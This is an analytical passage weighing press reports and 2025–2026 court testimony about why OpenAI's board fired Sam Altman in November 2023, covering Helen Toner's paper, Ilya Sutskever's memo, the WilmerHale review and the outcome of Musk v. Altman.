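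American lawyers commonly say that a nonprofit director has duties of care, loyalty and obedience. Care means making decisions with reasonable attention and information. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own, which rules out using the seat for private gain or leaking confidential information. Obedience means keeping the organisation to its stated purpose.

The facts don't support a complaint of disloyalty against Toner very well, though it is the obvious one to make. In the reported exchanges, Altman did not accuse her of leaking secrets or making money from the paper, and the paper's criticism of OpenAI concerned public events. At a charity, loyalty to the organisation means loyalty to its purpose, so harm to the for-profit company matters only so far as it harms the mission. A regulator's penalty might have harmed the mission by taking money or staff time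 that OpenAI needed for safety research. But a director could also reasonably believe that honest public discussion of a race between AI companies served humanity better than silence.

Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggested a more specific charge, that Toner had ties to the rival she praised. Eddy asked about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, which Sutskever recalled only vaguely, and then about Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with the same organisation. Sutskever confirmed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who worked at Anthropic with her brother Dario. Toner said the board had adopted a standard before April 2023 under which a director had an unacceptable conflict only if closely involved with a competing developer. A former employer's links by marriage fall well short of that standard.

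Toner is more open to criticism on the duty of care. By Bloomberg's account, she alerted the other directors to the paper only after Altman had complained about it. A director who knew that OpenAI was under investigation could have sent her colleagues the passages before publication, or at least warned them. She would have given up little academic independence, because she need not have let them change a word. Her apology seems to concede roughly this. A private rebuke was a proportionate response to this lapse in judgement, but removing her from the board would not have been, at least on the strength of the paper alone.

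Even a serious breach by Toner would not have excused misleading the directors about it. Altman was a director too, and his colleagues could not judge her conduct properly if he gave them false information about what the others thought.

### Whether the directors were already discussing Altman's dismissal

How one judges the firing depends partly on when the directors began to discuss dismissing Altman. If they began only after he started his campaign against Toner, they could look like colleagues retaliating on behalf of a friend. If they were discussing it before then, the campaign confirmed doubts they already had.

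In a May 2024 interview quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. She added that the directors were then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* places those talks in October 2023.

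Other evidence is consistent with this but less precise. One person told Bloomberg in December 2023 that directors had begun talking about removing Altman "earlier in the fall", which could mean a few weeks before the paper or a few days after it. According to the later Times account, Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking behind Altman's back for months. At the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, though this dates his private doubts rather than any board discussions.

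Toner said in her deposition that the talks started when Sutskever contacted her to express serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), also writing on The Verge's live blog. Their notes do not give the date. If he contacted her before the paper appeared, he was complaining to Toner about Altman within weeks, at most, of telling Altman that he supported removing her. That would be awkward for Sutskever but not impossible, since he could have thought both that Altman was unfit to run OpenAI and that Toner had behaved badly. If he contacted her afterwards, Altman's lobbying might have helped prompt him.

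Nearly all of this comes from people who voted for the dismissal or were close to those who did, and they have an interest in showing that the board did not fire Altman over a personal grievance. Their account has at least been consistent. Two people familiar with the discussions told Time magazine in December 2023 that the attempt to remove Toner had not spurred the decision but was one of several incidents that convinced the directors they could not trust Altman. Toner said much the same under oath. In a deposition passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she listed Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, complaints from two of his senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes". McCauley listed at least six incidents, including the remark about Toner.

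The directors had therefore most likely started to consider dismissing Altman by the time he began lobbying against Toner, perhaps only weeks earlier. His lobbying then gave them a complaint that was unusually easy to check, because they could ask McCauley whether she wanted Toner gone. For most of their other complaints, they had to rely on what executives told them about events inside the company.

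## The report's other claims tested by later accounts, December 2023 to 2026

Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors was the longest list of the executives' complaints. He answered questions about it in his October 2025 deposition, and jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley in May 2026. This testimony and a review that OpenAI commissioned from a law firm cover most of what the Times reported about the board, apart from the dispute over the paper.

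### Altman's candour

Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the board. Sutskever put it more strongly on the first page of his memo, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He confirmed under oath that this had been his view and that he had thought dismissal was appropriate.

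He had already discussed the subject with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

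Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, went through the memo with Sutskever, many of the allegations turned out to have come from Murati too.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Whom he did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Lightcap | Lightcap |
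| Altman lied to Murati about the executive Jason Kwon's view of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review | Murati | Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | |

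Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He said he realized in hindsight that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Because most of the memo's examples came from Murati, they do not independently confirm one another. But Sutskever did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The memo also suggested other people the directors might talk to, and Sutskever did not know whether the directors had done so.

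The examples Eddy raised are mostly about how Altman treated his executives, so they only indirectly support the board's public complaint about what he told the directors.

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She knows first-hand what Altman told her, though the lawyers would know better what they had decided. She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

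Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him. By 2026 she ran her own AI start-up, which gave her some reason to make him look bad, but her testimony suited neither side. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she told the court the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that the problems with Altman continued after he came back.

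The directors' own experience is better evidence of how Altman dealt with the board. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that Altman had little interest in helping it do its job. Zilis, who was still a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT, said the entire board objected strongly to learning of it that way. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, and her account of the release matches Toner's.

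The board's phrase "not consistently candid" covers both omissions, such as failing to mention a product launch, and lies. Toner and McCauley accused Altman of both. The Ringer (2026) quoted Toner on his "habit of putting words in other people's mouths" and McCauley on "a toxic culture of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "repeated crisis events" arising from his behaviour and said the directors doubted that they could trust what he told them. Fortune (2026) quoted Toner as saying of the decision to remove him, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause."

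### The WilmerHale review and Altman's testimony

OpenAI gave its fullest reply in March 2024, when the review that Taylor and Summers oversaw ended. In an update to Altman and Taylor's messages to staff, Taylor wrote that he and Summers had interviewed several leading law firms before choosing WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. When OpenAI announced the result, it also expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the investigation report.

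WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's decision and reasons. The summary does not give the firm's opinion on whether Altman had misled the directors.

The review criticized the directors for acting quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed under oath that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

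WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding gives Altman some support, but it does not show that the directors were wrong to remove him. Few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and the directors did not have to show that they had no choice. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, told jurors that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission.

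Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so outsiders have reason to want more than a summary. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he had been too far from the investigation to judge its integrity. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

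Altman's testimony in May 2026 supplied few new facts about the firing. Molo used his cross-examination to try to damage Altman's credibility. According to Bloomberg Government, he began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* called the cross-examination a "much needed win" for Musk, whose case had gone poorly until then. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers drew on both testimony from Altman's former colleagues and older criticism from his business career.

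Sutskever had a financial reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI. In October 2025 he still had a stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, he did not withdraw the memo's main accusation.

The report's best-supported claim about the board is that Altman lacked candour. Four former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, have said so under oath, each partly from personal experience. The inquiry before the firing was weak, because the directors acted on a long document whose author had checked very little of it.

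### The empty seats and Sutskever's change of side

The New York Times reported that the directors vetted four candidates for one vacant position and could not agree on any of them. It did not name the candidates or report how the directors split on each, but it said the stalemate further divided Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

The three departures in 2023 also left the four directors who eventually voted against Altman with enough votes to remove him. Removal required a majority of all directors in office, so four votes would have fallen short on the nine-member board at the start of the year.

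| Directors in office | Votes needed | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 | One vote short |
| 8 | 5 | One vote short |
| 7 | 4 | Enough |
| 6 | 4 | Enough |

With nine directors, they would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd as well. Once two of those three had left, they needed nobody else.

A single vacancy also mattered enough to argue over for months because one new director could have given either side a majority. If Sutskever still voted with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three. A seventh director who sided with Altman would have given him four votes out of seven, enough to remove Toner. One who sided with the independent directors would have given them the four votes they needed to dismiss Altman without Sutskever. After Sutskever changed sides, Altman would have needed two new allies to protect him, since four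 votes are still a majority of seven.

In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the board to change in a way that would let it replace Altman. Molo had shown Sutskever the article, and when Eddy asked him whether that was correct, he said yes. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the run of departures produced one. For "at least a year", he had considered removing Altman, though he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for most of that time.

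After describing the leaders' talks about removing Toner, the reporters wrote that Sutskever "did the unexpected" and sided with board members to oust Altman. The move surprised Altman, but Sutskever's doubts were at least a year old by then and began well before the paper. By Toner's account, he approached her with his concerns. The report makes him look as if he joined other people's plan late, when he seems to have done more than anyone to start it.

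Sutskever may have told Altman that he supported removing Toner partly because he disapproved of the paper and partly because it was easier to agree with a chief executive from whom he was hiding his real opinion. After Toner's departure, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had the three votes needed on a board of five to remove Altman, at least until the board filled her seat. Sutskever did not claim to have reasoned this way, and his memory of the conversation was poor.

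Sutskever abruptly changed his mind after the firing. Two people told the Times reporters that Brockman's wife, Anna, urged him at OpenAI's office on the Sunday to reverse course, and within hours he signed the employees' letter. In his deposition he said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. That matches WilmerHale's finding that the old board did not foresee that its decision would destabilise the company.

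### Growth against safety

Metz and colleagues wrote that some directors wanted to balance growth with safety and worried that Altman was too focused on expansion. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not led to his firing. The two accounts are compatible, because the reporters described a source of tension on the board and did not say it was why the directors fired him.

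The directors' later explanations mostly agree with WilmerHale. Toner and McCauley talked about honesty and oversight, and neither said that OpenAI was about to release something dangerous. Safety mattered to them because they had to rely on Altman for information about it. In her May 2024 interview, Toner complained that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, begins its account of the directors' growing distrust with something Altman told them in winter 2022 about the company's joint safety board. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

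A director can think the current model is harmless and still refuse to keep a chief executive she can't trust about safety checks. WilmerHale would presumably have counted that as a loss of trust, so its finding does not mean that safety was irrelevant. Schizer told the court that, assuming Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said none was necessary, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His opinion depends on that assumption, and Sutskever, whose memo raised the matter, could not say whether the review had taken place.

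Evidence that OpenAI was becoming more commercial is easier to find, but most of it comes from employees. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there until the end of 2024, told jurors that the company had moved away from research and towards products. She also thought the directors who joined after the firing lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Such evidence describes the company's direction but does not show what any director was thinking in November 2023.

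### The reported attempt to remove Altman in 2021

The claim that Anthropic's founders asked the board to remove Altman before they left has gained little support since. Sally Aldous, an Anthropic spokeswoman, said the founders had left on "mutually agreeable terms" after reasonably amicable negotiations. In a second statement, the company said there had been no attempt to "oust" Altman at the time they left. Read strictly, that wording does not rule out an earlier attempt, though Anthropic may not have meant it so narrowly.

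In his memo, Sutskever described a quarrel from before the split, but it concerned Brockman's job rather than Altman's. He wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In his deposition, he said he did not know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. He did not mention in those answers anyone asking the board to remove Altman.

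Researchers who wanted Brockman gone might well have complained to the directors about Altman too, when he would not decide. The reporters' sources may also have confused two separate disputes. McCauley, a director since 2018, would be well placed to know. No one who was there has described the events on the record, so the claim still rests on three anonymous accounts, and the company has directly denied it.

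### The remark about destroying the company

Sutskever has confirmed the substance of what Toner told the executives after the firing. According to the report, Kwon said on a video call that the directors were endangering OpenAI's future and violating their responsibilities. Toner disagreed and said that the company's destruction "could be consistent with its mission". Sutskever remembered the executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied with something to the effect that it was consistent, and put it "even more directly than that".

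Anyone who takes the mission seriously must accept the weaker statement, with "could" rather than "would", because a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity might someday have to let its company fail. Sutskever accepted it for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but he thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. The employees' letter used "would", and Sutskever's recollection is closer to the letter than to the report.

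Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that she had made the remark in response to what she took as intimidation by a company lawyer, who argued that the directors would breach their legal duties if they did not resign at once and OpenAI fell apart. Her point was that the mission came before the company, which was correct under OpenAI's rules at the time. But the remark was a badly judged reply to executives who feared for their jobs and their colleagues, and they put it in the letter that helped force the directors out. Nothing suggests that she wanted the company to collapse. The reporters added that the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman, and WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems.

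### The merger talks with Anthropic

The report does not mention that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic during the same weekend. In answer to Eddy's questions, Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors, on a call on 18 or 19 November, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a second call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic group was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not recall, and the talks ended almost immediately.

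Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive of all.

Sutskever's recollection helps Altman's side, since Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month earlier. But the proposal came after the firing, when the directors had lost their chief executive and president, and senior staff were in revolt. A board in that position might reasonably talk to a rival run by former OpenAI researchers. The talks would be evidence of a motive for the firing only if they had begun before it, and Sutskever said they came afterwards. His account of Toner's enthusiasm is a single recollection, given two years later by the director who most disliked the idea.

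### How Musk v. Altman ended

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jurors took less than two hours and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case.

Musk had argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He had three years to bring the trust claim. According to the Daily Journal, he said the breach was not complete, or he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The judge had twice refused to end the case over the time limit before trial because she thought a jury should settle the disputed facts.

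Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jurors did not need to decide separately whether Microsoft had aided a breach. They also did not decide whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, as OpenAI had argued. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

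The jury therefore made no finding on whether Altman had deceived the directors or whether they were right to fire him. A verdict for Musk would not have settled those questions either, since his claims concerned the use of a charity's assets. His lawyers brought up the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility and to argue that the nonprofit had lost control of the company. The jurors could decide that Musk had sued too late without deciding whether to believe Toner, McCauley or Murati.
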